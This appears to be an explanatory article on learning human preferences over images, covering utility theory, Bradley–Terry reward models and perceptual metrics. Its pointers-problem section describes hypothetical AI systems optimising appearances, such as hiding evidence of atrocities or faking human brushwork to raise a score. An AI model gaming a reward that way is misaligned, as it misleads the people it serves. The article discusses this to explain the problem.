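# Learning human preferences over images, and the difficulty of defining a utility function over pixels

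## Images, preferences and utility functions

Learning human preferences over images means fitting a numerical score to the choices people make between pictures, then using it to pick or produce pictures that people will like. Engineers who build text-to-image systems, which turn a written prompt into a picture, use such scores routinely. They learn the score from choices because nobody knows how to write it down. A person shown two pictures of a harbour at dusk can usually say within seconds which is better, but cannot state the rule as a formula over colour values. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Nathan Lambert likewise explains that developers collect human preferences as a proxy because they cannot specify precisely what people want from a model's output.

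### Pixel space

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel of a colour image holds three numbers, for the strength of its red, green and blue light, and in the usual format each is a whole number from 0 to 255. An image 512 pixels wide and 512 high is therefore a list of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers in a fixed order. Pixel space is the set of all such lists for a given image size. At this size, it contains 256^786,432 images, or about 10 to the power 1.9 million. For comparison, physicists estimate that the observable universe contains around 10 to the power 80 atoms.

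Nearly all possible images are noise. *Recomposed realities* (Juvonen and Siltanen, 2025) calculates that there are 2^8,000,000 possible greyscale images of one million pixels, and observes that only a tiny fraction would resemble photographs. It adds that people often cannot see small changes to a few pixels, so a recognisable picture has a great many near copies that look the same.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of the region where recognisable pictures lie, meaning the number of independent variables needed to describe the images in it. Their method uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours, since the number of neighbours grows faster with radius in a set of higher dimension. Each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had 150,528 values, but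 the estimated dimension was between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours the calculation used. To check the method, they generated pictures of basenji dogs with a network that takes 128 input numbers, holding all but ten of the inputs at zero. The estimate settled near ten, matching the number of inputs that could vary.

The estimates of 26 to 43 dimensions are probably better read as lower bounds. *3L-D* (2026), which presents a dataset of low-light photographs, warns that such estimators tend to come out too low when the true dimension is high, and that noise disturbs them. Even if the true dimension were ten times higher, recognisable pictures would occupy a very thin part of pixel space, and people's judgements are almost entirely about pictures in that part. A function of pixel values, however, returns a number for every point in the space, including images of pure noise.

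### Utility functions

A utility function gives every option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. Such a function can exist only if the preferences meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or ranks them equal. Transitivity means that someone who ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, also ranks C at least as high as A. For a finite set of options, these two conditions are also enough to guarantee that a utility function exists.

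Pixel space is enormous but finite, so the theorem applies to it. If a person's preferences over images are complete and transitive, a utility function over pixels exists, and one could construct it by ranking all the images and numbering them in order. But there are too many images to rank, and nobody knows a shorter rule that would give the same order.

People's preferences may not meet the conditions. Completeness looks doubtful when the options differ in kind. A person may have no settled ranking between a war photograph and a cartoon of a cat, although a researcher who treats every choice as a preference will always record one. Transitivity can fail when a different feature stands out in each comparison. Someone might choose picture A over B for its colours, B over C for its composition, and C over A because C fits the prompt. The classic reply is the money pump: a person with such a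 cycle would trade C for B, then B for A, then pay a little to swap A for C, ending up with the original picture and less money. This argument concerns what a rational person should do. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert looks at what people who label data actually do. He concludes that the conditions mostly fail because preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is asked, and can form cycles. Both points can be right, and together they imply that a utility function idealises a person's preferences rather than describing them accurately.

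A utility function can record only the order of a person's preferences, or also how much better one picture is than another. If only the order matters, the numbers 1, 2, 3 work as well as 1, 2, 900. Measuring how much better requires a scale, and Frank Ramsey, followed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to construct one from choices between lotteries. Suppose a person ranks a dull picture lowest, a decent one in the middle and a superb one highest. She can have either the decent picture for certain, or a lottery that yields the superb picture with some probability and otherwise the dull one. If she is indifferent when the chance of the superb picture is 3/4, the decent picture lies three quarters of the way up her scale. The utilities could be 0, 0.75 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5, because the zero point and the unit are conventions. For that reason, nobody can directly compare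 one person's numbers with another's, or add them up, without a further assumption about how the two scales line up.

A program that makes several candidate pictures and keeps the one with the highest score uses only the ordering given by the utility function. A program that trains an image generator to raise its average score also uses the scale. Suppose one generator produces images scoring 2 and 4, and another produces images scoring 0 and 5, each with equal frequency. The first generator has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. If the top score changes from 5 to 10, the ranking of the four images stays the same, but the second generator's average rises to 5 and is now the higher one.

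### The Bradley–Terry model

Few people would sit through thousands of lotteries over pictures. A more convenient route to a scale starts from the fact that choices vary. When two pictures are close in quality, different people, or one person on different days, will split between them; when one is far better, nearly everyone picks it. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns this into a formula. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of two images, then

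P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The formula gives image A a 50% chance of being chosen over image B when their scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, 88% at 2 points and 95% at 3. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In practice, researchers use the formula in reverse to infer score gaps from comparisons, in which a person judges which of two images is better, usually for a given prompt. If people chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, researchers infer a gap of about 1 point. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every image's score doesn't change the probabilities.

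The model is an assumption that data can contradict. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the gaps add up to 2, and the model predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time, but they may not. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey of preference learning, lists preference cycles and differences between annotators among the ways real choices violate the assumption. A gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If 95% of people reject a picture because of a slight smudge in one corner, the model scores it three points lower, even though the smudge may bother none of them very much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process of human feedback and does not claim that values really are single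 numbers.

Public rankings of image generators use the same idea. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, users vote between two images without knowing which model made which, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings, which were first used in chess and rely on essentially the same formula in different units. In late September 2026 the highest rating was 1195, for OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, and the lowest was 455, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022. Under the usual chess convention, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, the newer model would win about 98.6% of votes against the older one. The zero point is again arbitrary, so GPT Image 2's fall from 1339 in an earlier edition of the leaderboard to 1171 in the September edition does not show that its pictures got worse.

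### Embeddings, generators and reward models

A leaderboard rates a few hundred models at most, each with thousands of votes, but scoring a picture that nobody has judged requires a system that can recognise what is in it. Raw pixel values are a poor starting point, because shifting a photograph of a dog sideways by three pixels changes a large share of them, though the photograph looks the same to any viewer. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a trained network produces to summarise an image or a text, and a good one hardly changes under such a shift. The best-known network of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one part for images and one for captions, and both produce lists of the same length. OpenAI trained them on captioned pictures from the web, so that the lists for a picture and its own caption end up close together and those for mismatched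 pairs end up far apart. As Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pick-a-Pic*, a program measures the fit between a prompt and an image by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

An image embedding leaves out some of the information in the image, and any score computed from the embedding alone can't reflect what is missing. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether CLIP scores a correct caption for an image higher than an incorrect one. When the incorrect caption mentioned an extra object or attribute, CLIP was right 89.9% of the time. On a test of where objects are, such as whether one thing is above another, it was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected by chance.

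A generator is a model that produces images, and most generators in research on image preferences use diffusion. In training, engineers add random noise to real pictures at many different strengths, and a network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time, with the prompt guiding each step, until an image remains. A different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt, so a user can ask for four versions. Because the network learned from real pictures, its outputs mostly fall in or near the thin region of recognisable images. The base model is the generator before anyone trains it against a score for human preference.

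A reward model supplies that score. It is a neural network that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a single number. Engineers substitute this number for u in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the network until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. Unlike a table of ratings, the network can score new images. It approximates the true preference, meaning what the person or group would choose on consideration. Su and colleagues note that a reward model for images has to reflect both whether the picture matches the prompt and whether it looks good. Because both go into a single number, a high mark on one can make up for a low mark on the other.

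### From comparisons to images

A person compares images, the comparisons train a reward model, and a search or training process uses the model's score to produce images. ImageReward, an early and widely used example, included all of these steps. According to *SAIL* (2026), a paper on aligning image generators with little human feedback, ImageReward's developers trained a reward model on 137,000 comparisons and then used its score to adjust a diffusion model.

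Quick choices between images may not fully express a person's true preference. On the website that Kirstain and colleagues built, a user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The site then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The site records the prompt, the images and the choice. That choice depends on what the user had in mind, which two images happened to appear, and how much attention the user gave them.

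The reward model is trained on these comparisons, but even half a million choices cover only a tiny fraction of pixel space. Many different functions would agree with all of the choices and still disagree about other images. The choices alone therefore don't determine which of these functions training will find, or whether it will rank new images as people would.

The score can then be used to select or generate images. The most conservative method generates several images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so the result is always something the base model could have produced. A stronger method changes the generator to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for moving far from the base model. A search can also alter pixel values directly, without the generator, and so can reach any point in pixel space. The question for each method is how far the score can rise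 before overoptimisation begins, meaning that true preference stops rising with it.

The reward model will give the final images high scores because the process selected them for that, so its scores are weak evidence that people like the images. Better evidence comes from a fresh set of comparisons, in which people who do not know the scores choose between the new images and those of the base model.

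## Why a preference cannot be written as a rule about pixels

If images with similar pixel values always earned similar judgements, scoring a new picture would be easy. A program could store a few thousand pictures that people had already scored and give each new one the score of its nearest neighbour. This needs a measure of nearness, and the usual one is the mean squared error (MSE): subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. For images x and y with N values each,

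MSE(x, y) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) explain why engineers had relied on this measure for more than fifty years. It takes very little computation, has no parameters to set and is easy to minimise, but it poorly reflects what people see.

### Squared error

Changes to an image can have the same mean squared error and look very different to a viewer. In a grey picture of a fence, vertical stripes 9 pixels wide alternate between brightness 100 and 160. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right, with the pattern continuing at the left edge, changes one in every nine pixels by 60, so the mean squared error is 60²/9 = 400. A viewer would take the shifted picture for the original. Raising or lowering the brightness of each original pixel by 20 at random also gives an error of 20² = 400, but leaves grain all over the picture. Raising every pixel by 20 gives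 the same error too, and the result looks like the same fence in slightly better light.

Wang and Bovik added a constant to every pixel in one copy of a photograph, and the same constant with random signs to the pixels in another. The two copies had the same error of 400 but very different quality. In another test, adding random noise to a portrait of Einstein gave an error of 309, while shifting the portrait slightly sideways, which hardly affects how it looks, gave 871.

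These failures have been traced to four assumptions built into the formula. It ignores where each pixel is, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the error unchanged. It ignores how the error relates to the picture, although the same error pattern can be hard to see in one picture and obvious in another. It ignores whether a pixel became lighter or darker. It also gives every pixel equal weight, although noise is far more visible on a smooth face than in a patterned area.

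All the images with the same squared error from an original form a sphere around it in pixel space. Wang and Bovik wrote a program that moves along such a sphere, and it found both excellent copies and badly degraded ones. The distance from a picture that people like is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will like the new one. The direction of the change matters, and pixel space has hundreds of thousands of independent directions.

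### Structural similarity

The first widely used repair was the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares small patches taken from the same place in two images. It multiplies three factors, for brightness, contrast and structure:

SSIM(x, y) = [2μₓμᵧ/(μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓσᵧ/(σₓ² + σᵧ²)] × [σₓᵧ/(σₓσᵧ)]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ is the standard deviation of its pixel values, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. The full version adds small constants to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Identical patches score 1. The program averages the patch scores over the whole image.

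If we treat the fence as a single patch and leave out the constants, the brightened version scores 0.99 and the noisy one 0.82, which is the right order. But the shifted version scores 0.78, below the noisy one, because the structure factor compares pixels in matching positions and the shift has moved the edges. Einstein's portrait has the same problem: the shifted version scores 0.40 and the noisy one 0.58.

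Wang and Bovik describe a further repair that breaks each image into small waves of different sizes and directions, then checks whether neighbouring waves have all moved by the same amount. It correctly scores the shifted portrait higher than the noisy one, at 0.93 to 0.81. But an engineer had to notice that people overlook small shifts and then write that fact into the formula. People overlook many other changes, and nobody has a complete list of them.

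### Distances between network features

A neural network trained to recognise objects has had to learn which changes in an image to ignore. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested whether such a network's internal numbers, called features, give a better measure of the distance between images than pixels do. Their measure, LPIPS, feeds both images through the network and collects the features that each layer produces at every position. It treats the features at each position as a vector, scales these vectors to the same length and multiplies each feature by a learned weight. Then it squares the differences between the two images' features, averages them over positions and adds the results from all the layers.

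"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric" reports 484,000 human judgements, collected to test how well measures of image similarity match human perception. Most came from a task in which people saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds per choice. The distortions included blur, noise, compression, shifts and the typical faults of neural networks. Five people judged each test case, and a measure earned credit for the share who agreed with it, so random guessing would score 50%.

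| Method | Average agreement with human judgements |
|---|---|
| Squared pixel distance | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| Features of three object-recognition networks | 67.0% to 68.9% |
| A typical person | 73.9% |

SSIM did no better than squared pixel distance, partly because the test included shifts and warps, which SSIM was not designed to handle. The best network closed about half the gap between pixel distance's score and a typical person's. A method that always picked the more popular answer would score higher than a typical person. Networks with random weights did much worse than trained ones, so most of the gain came from training.

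Zhang and colleagues concluded that features good for recognising things are also good for judging how alike two images look. Later work has weakened this conclusion. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether a perceptual distance needs deep features at all, and cites evidence that better classifiers can produce worse distances. Networks also respond to images differently from people, since an attacker can completely alter a network's output with changes too small for people to notice.

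In 2018, Zhang and colleagues retrained an entire network on several hundred thousand human judgements of small image patches. Compared with a network whose features they had kept fixed and only reweighted, it did better on the kinds of distortion in the training data but worse on the output of real image-processing programs. Even this many judgements did not teach the network a rule that carried over to new kinds of image.

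They also point out that similarity depends on what the viewer has in mind. Whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, for example, depends on whether the viewer is thinking about color or shape. They used small patches partly to avoid this ambiguity, but it is unavoidable when people judge whole pictures.

### How vision models group whole pictures

Researchers test similarity between whole images with an odd-one-out task, in which a person or a network sees three images and picks the one that doesn't belong. The network pairs the two images with the closest embeddings and picks the third. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they respond more to background colour and texture.

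In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that models handle close distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. One standard image classifier placed lizards near plants and fruit, which share their textures and backgrounds. When asked to pick the odd one out of three images from broadly different categories, unmodified models agreed with most people in 36% to 57% of cases, where guessing would give 33%.

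To correct this, the researchers first trained a small adapter on top of a frozen vision model, using an existing set of human odd-one-out choices, to create a "teacher" that imitated people's choices. They then used the teacher to label millions of new triplets drawn from about a million images, because the human data covered only a few thousand images and large models trained directly on it would overfit. Finally, they trained other models on the teacher's labels. Agreement on the broad categories rose to between 66% and 69%. The models could exceed the 62% rate at which individual people agreed with one another because their target was the majority choice.

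The adapter shows that much of the information people use was already in the embedding, but the plain distance between embeddings gave it too little weight. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), a forerunner of this work, found that a linear transformation of a network's embeddings brings them much closer to human judgements, including on images it was not fitted to. Muttenthaler and colleagues' teacher, which also only transforms a frozen model's embeddings linearly, reached 61.7% on a test where disagreement between people limits any method to about 67%. Training on human judgements can correct the weighting, but it cannot restore information that the embedding has lost, as may have happened with the positions of objects in CLIP.

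General-purpose models did not solve the problem when the team tested them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that newer ones have since replaced, matched or slightly beat the better unmodified vision models but fell well short of the retrained ones.

### The pointers problem

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not give a utility function, because we could measure how similar two harbour scenes are without knowing which is better. Someone who has only typed a prompt also has no original to compare an image with.

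A rule for preference also has to account for latent variables, which are features of the world that people infer from the pixels. Suppose a woman is choosing a photograph from her sister's wedding. She cares whether the bride is smiling, whether the bride is her sister, and whether the moment really happened. A trained network can usually detect the smile, but it needs other photographs of the sister to recognise her, and the pixels may contain no evidence of whether the moment happened.

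*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes the general difficulty. It treats a person as someone who uses a mental model of the world to choose actions that maximise expected utility. She observes a few of the variables in that model, such as the light reaching her eyes. She infers the rest, such as trees, other people and their happiness, and these are what she mainly cares about. She cares about their actual state, not just her estimate of it. For example, she wants her friends to be happy, not merely to look happy to her. But her choices can depend only on her estimates, so anyone who learns her preferences from her choices is learning from those estimates, including the mistaken ones.

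In Wentworth's main example, an AI system shows someone images of different possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but none of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In a few other worlds, mass graves appear in news photographs, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system may infer that people want mass graves kept out of the news.

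A comment below the post gives the algebra. Write O for what a person can observe and Z for what she cannot, and define a new function that averages over the unknown part:

u*(O) = E[u(O, Z) | O]

A person who maximises u* makes the same choices as one who maximises u, so we cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether she cares about hidden facts or only about appearances.

Suppose a buyer values a certain painting at 10 if a person painted it and at 4 if a generator made it. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that a person painted it, she will act as though it were worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. A function of pixels that returns 8.2 for this image predicts her choices perfectly, as long as she learns nothing more. But a generator trained to increase that function's output can do so by adding convincing brushwork. As she becomes nearly certain that a person painted the image, its score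 approaches 10, even though by her own standards it is worth only 4 because a generator made it.

Wentworth objects to having people rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures of the results, because people cannot work out all the consequences of an action, their models of the world may be wrong, and some actions may not fit into those models at all. In a harder case he raises, someone sincerely cares about the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. If the system adopts her model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, her utility function may refer to nothing in it. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to find which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's head correspond to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile concerns a different problem, that of leaving out part of what people want.

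One objection from readers of the post was that ordinary language solves the problem, because a capable system will correctly interpret a word like "happiness". One commenter, writing after GPT-4 appeared, said that a language model asked to pass the butter can identify which yellow object to pass. The reply in the thread was that the system may well contain a matching concept, but its designers still have to find it and connect the training signal to it. The objection is stronger now than it was in 2020, because AI systems act on plain instructions every day. It helps less with pictures, because even a system that perfectly understands "painted by a person" can't tell whether a person painted an image if the image contains no sign of it.

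Other commenters denied that people care about hidden facts for their own sake. On this view, someone wants a friend to be really happy because a false impression tends to fail later, and she ultimately cares about her own future impressions. If so, a function of appearances would be the right target for any picture whose origin the viewer will never discover. The algebra above shows why choices between pictures cannot settle this. A better test would be to offer people the truth about a picture they already enjoy and see whether they want it.

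Another objection was that people have no single set of true values, because what a person wants depends on the level at which an observer describes her. That may be right, but each description would still refer to things like people and paintings rather than to colour values. A later reviewer of the post noted that the problem closely resembles the "ontological crisis" that Peter de Blanc had described earlier, in which an agent replaces its model of the world and has to reinterpret its goals. The reviewer also criticised Wentworth for giving the person a fixed model, when real people revise theirs as they learn. They suggested treating a person's model as a loose framework that many detailed theories of the world could fill in, so that her values would still apply under each theory.

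### One picture, two labels

People's ratings of an image can depend on what they are told about it, so preference is not a function of pixels alone. Several experiments have tested this by changing only the label. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people each rated 28 images. The experimenters randomly labelled 14 of the images as AI-made and 14 as human-made for each person. People rated images lower when the label said AI, by an average of 0.18 points across qualities such as colour, complexity, skill and likability. The effect size was d = 0.51 overall, 0.57 for how expensive the image seemed and 0.48 for skill.

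These figures measure the effect's consistency more than its size. Here, d is the average difference in ratings divided by the spread of that difference between participants. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.51 means that about 70% of people gave lower ratings under the AI label. It does not mean that the label matters more than a visible difference in quality between two pictures.

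Other experiments also found that labelling an image as human-made or AI-made affects how people judge it. *Humans versus AI* describes one in which Chiarella and colleagues showed people two abstract paintings, both by human artists, and randomly labelled one as AI-made. Participants tended to prefer the one labelled as human-made. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) reviews a 2020 experiment by Ragot, Martin and Cojean, in which the label had small effects on liking and on perceived beauty, novelty and meaning.

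The most systematic evidence is Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on perception, across 6 studies, and on emotion and valuation, across 27. It had a moderate effect on what people took the work to mean, across 26 studies. This pattern makes sense if the label mainly changes what viewers believe about the picture and only slightly changes how it looks to them. The effect varied with the audience's age and the style of art, and much of the variation remained unexplained. De Rooij told PsyPost, in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, that the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies and that researchers should check it in galleries and museums.

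*Humans versus AI* also reports that Chamberlain and colleagues found less bias against AI art after people watched videos of robots physically making it. Viewers may be using the AI label to judge how much effort went into a work, rather than objecting to the machine itself. If so, effort is one of the latent variables they care about.

Even without labels, people form beliefs about who made a picture, and they are often wrong. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) asked thousands of people about the same 50 pictures. They could not reliably tell AI-made art from human art, and AI-made pictures were slightly overrepresented among their favourites. Yet for every picture, those who chose it as a favourite were more likely than others to think a person had made it, by 5.3 to 38.1 percentage points. This is a correlation, and liking a picture may lead people to think a person made it, rather than the other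 way round. Either way, a viewer who cares who made a picture can be wrong about that and still choose confidently.

### What the function needs besides pixels

A utility function over images needs more arguments than the image. It needs the prompt or purpose, since a good logo may be a bad illustration, and the person judging, because people differ. It also needs the facts behind the picture that this person cares about, such as who made it, how, and whether the scene it shows is real. The function could be written as u(image, purpose, person, facts). A reward model that takes an image and a prompt has the first argument and part of the second. For what is missing, it can only learn an average over the people and circumstances in its training data.

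For many uses, such as a phone background or a video game texture, people mostly care how an image looks. *Judging AI-generated paintings* cites an experiment in which people preferred AI paintings to human ones when the paintings were unlabeled, even though they could tell them apart at better than chance.

Comparing pictures from the same generator also removes much of the problem. Suppose a viewer scores an AI-made picture at q(image) − b, where q depends on how the picture looks and b is a penalty for its being AI-made. Both pictures carry the penalty, so it cancels out of the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model trained on such comparisons can then rank that generator's pictures correctly without any information about authorship. This holds only if the penalty is the same for both pictures. De Rooij found that the bias varies with the style of art, which suggests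 that the penalty isn't always the same.

Facts about the subject do not cancel in this way. A person looking for a flat studies a photograph of the kitchen to learn what the room is like. If a program edited the photograph to widen the windows and hide the damp, people would probably prefer the edited version to the original in most comparisons, but it would be worse for her purpose.

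## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

Engineers who build reward models for images mostly leave aside the facts behind a picture. They fit only r(x, y), the part of the utility function that depends on the prompt x and the image y. The networks and datasets have grown a lot since 2023, but the basic construction has hardly changed.

### Collecting the comparisons

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from prompts that users had written for an image generator. A program chose 10,000 prompts that differed widely in meaning, each with four to nine images. Annotators from a professional labelling company, most of them college-educated, rated every image on whether it matched the prompt, looked right and was harmless. They then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. They followed written guidelines when these qualities conflicted, so the finished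 score reflects the guidelines as well as the annotators' taste. After two months the team had usable rankings for 8,878 prompts.

A ranking of k images contains k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so four images give 6 and nine give 36. This is how 8,878 prompts produced 136,892 comparisons, about 15 per prompt. The comparisons from one prompt are not independent evidence, because an annotator who misjudges one image gets several of them wrong at once.

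### The loss

A pretrained network, such as CLIP, produces embeddings of the image and the prompt. A scoring head, which is a very small network with a single output, turns them into a score. The head starts with arbitrary weights, so its first scores mean nothing. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the choices. For a comparison in which the annotator chose image A over image B for prompt x,

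loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The σ term is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the choice the annotator made. The loss is close to 0 when that probability is close to 100%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 3.0 when it is 5%. Minimising the total loss over all comparisons means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

As a toy example, suppose the network summarises each picture in two numbers, and the head multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Picture A has features (3, 1), picture B has (1, 3), and the weights are (0.2, 0.4). Then A scores 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.0 and B scores 1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.4, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is about 40%. The annotator chose A, so the loss is −log 0.401 ≈ 0.91.

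Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For this head, the change is

step size × (1 − P) × (features of A − features of B)

where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With a step size of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 0.6 × (2, −2) = (0.12, −0.12), and the weights become (0.32, 0.28). A now scores 1.24 and B scores 1.16, so A's predicted chance has risen to 52% and the loss has dropped to 0.65. If the model had already given A a 95% chance, the same comparison would have moved the weights only about a twelfth as far.

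The update also changes the scores of pictures that nobody has judged. The score of a picture with features (4, 0) rises from 0.8 to 1.28, because the picture has even more of the feature that A had and B mostly lacked. This is how a reward model learns to score new images, but those scores can be wrong if the annotator chose A for some other reason.

In a real reward model, the same calculation runs back through the whole network, which has hundreds of millions or billions of weights. Xu and colleagues found that their model soon began to overfit, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. They got better results by freezing some of the pretrained layers and training the rest.

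Kirstain and colleagues let users of their website declare a tie, and they trained on ties too. For a tie, they set the target at 50% for each image, so the loss is lowest when both images have the same score. They wrote their loss as a divergence between two probability distributions, but the supplementary material to *HPSv3* (2025) shows that this is the same logistic loss when one image wins.

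### Scores for different prompts

The two images in a comparison share a prompt, and the loss contains only the difference between their scores. Suppose someone adds a bonus c(x) to every image, where c depends on the prompt but not on the image:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two images for the same prompt, so adding the same bonus to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Every picture of a harbour could score 100 points more than every picture of a cat, and the model would fit the training data just as well. If a harbour picture scores 2.1 and a cat picture scores 1.3, the comparisons aren't evidence that people like the harbour picture more. The relation between scores for different prompts comes from the network's structure and earlier training.

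This affects how we should read published scores. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) used the reward model of the same name to score images from 11 generators in 12 categories. The generator Kolors averaged 11.79 for characters and 9.87 for design. These averages don't show that Kolors is better at characters than at design, because they come from different prompts. We can compare its 11.79 for characters with Flux-dev's 11.70, because both generators made images for the same prompts and any bonus from those prompts is the same for both.

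### Networks behind the score

The simplest design scores an image with a weighted sum of the numbers in its CLIP embedding. The programmer who posts as RiversHaveWings (2021) computed CLIP embeddings for about 220,000 training photographs from AVA, a collection that people had rated from 1 to 10, and fitted a linear regression to predict each photograph's average rating. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, took the same approach in *LAION-Aesthetics_Predictor V1*, which its page describes as a linear estimator on top of CLIP. Its successor, the *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network. According to the *Model Card for AVA Image Clip Embeddings*, LAION used a scorer of this kind to pick attractive pictures from a collection of billions.

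The open-source LAION predictor learned from ratings of single pictures, not from comparisons. It doesn't take the prompt as an input, so it gives a beautiful picture of a cat the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a harbour. It also inherited a strong bias towards oil paintings, which Ma and colleagues found when they wanted to filter millions of photographs for quality. They retrained it on 20,000 images that they had annotated themselves.

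PickScore, the model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on their users' choices, does take the prompt into account. It has no separate head, because CLIP already produces a number for how well a text and an image match:

r(x, y) = T × (text embedding of x · image embedding of y)

The dot product is CLIP's usual measure of how well the two lists match, and T is a learned scaling factor. Kirstain and colleagues adjusted CLIP's weights until the resulting score predicted human choices. Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. HPSv2, from *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), is also CLIP fine-tuned on human choices.

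Both models summarise the image before using the prompt, so the summary has to contain whatever a prompt might mention. ImageReward avoids this by processing image and text together. It uses BLIP, a network that links each word of the prompt to particular regions of the image through a mechanism called cross-attention. Xu and colleagues tried both designs on the same set of comparisons, and BLIP predicted 65.1% of new choices correctly, while CLIP predicted 63.0%. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 helped BLIP by about as much, raising its accuracy from 63.1% to 65.1%.

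These 2023 models are still common baselines, but newer designs have overtaken them. HPSv3 puts a scoring head on Qwen2-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model (a large language model that also takes images as input), and Ma and colleagues trained all of its parameters. Their experiments separate the effect of the network from that of the data. On their test set, the full HPSv3 was right 76.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 63.5% when they kept the new data but used CLIP, and to 66.6% when they kept the large network but trained it only on the data behind HPSv2. Neither the larger network nor the newer data improved accuracy much without the other. A two-billion-parameter version of the network reached only 66.3%, so using a language model wasn't enough by itself.

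HPSv3 also represents each image's score as a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ produced by the network. It predicts the probability that one image is preferred by averaging the Bradley–Terry formula over both images' distributions. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are zero, the image with the higher mean has an 88% chance of being preferred. If both standard deviations are 2, that chance drops to about 73%. The network can therefore predict a nearly even chance without giving both images the same mean. This improved accuracy modestly, by 0.6 percentage points on the HPSv3 test set and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic's.

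### Who judged, and what they were asked

Kirstain and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media to judge images for Pick-a-Pic. They banned anyone who judged unreasonably fast and at first limited each account to 1,000 interactions. The version of the dataset they used for training holds 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. These users judged images for prompts they had just written, so they knew what they had meant, whereas paid annotators have to guess what the writer of a prompt meant.

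Annotators for HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2, judged images made for prompts that other people had written. *Human Preference Score v2* reports that the dataset contains 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images. The images include ordinary photographs and the output of several kinds of generator.

HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, holds 1.17 million comparisons, and 9 to 19 people judged each pair that the team annotated itself. To qualify, annotators had to match the verdicts of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The team told them to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, choose the image they preferred, and not judge only by how well it matched the text. About 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. They worked quickly. In one case from the HPSv3 supplement, 19 people took an average of 5.7 seconds, and the fastest took less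 than one.

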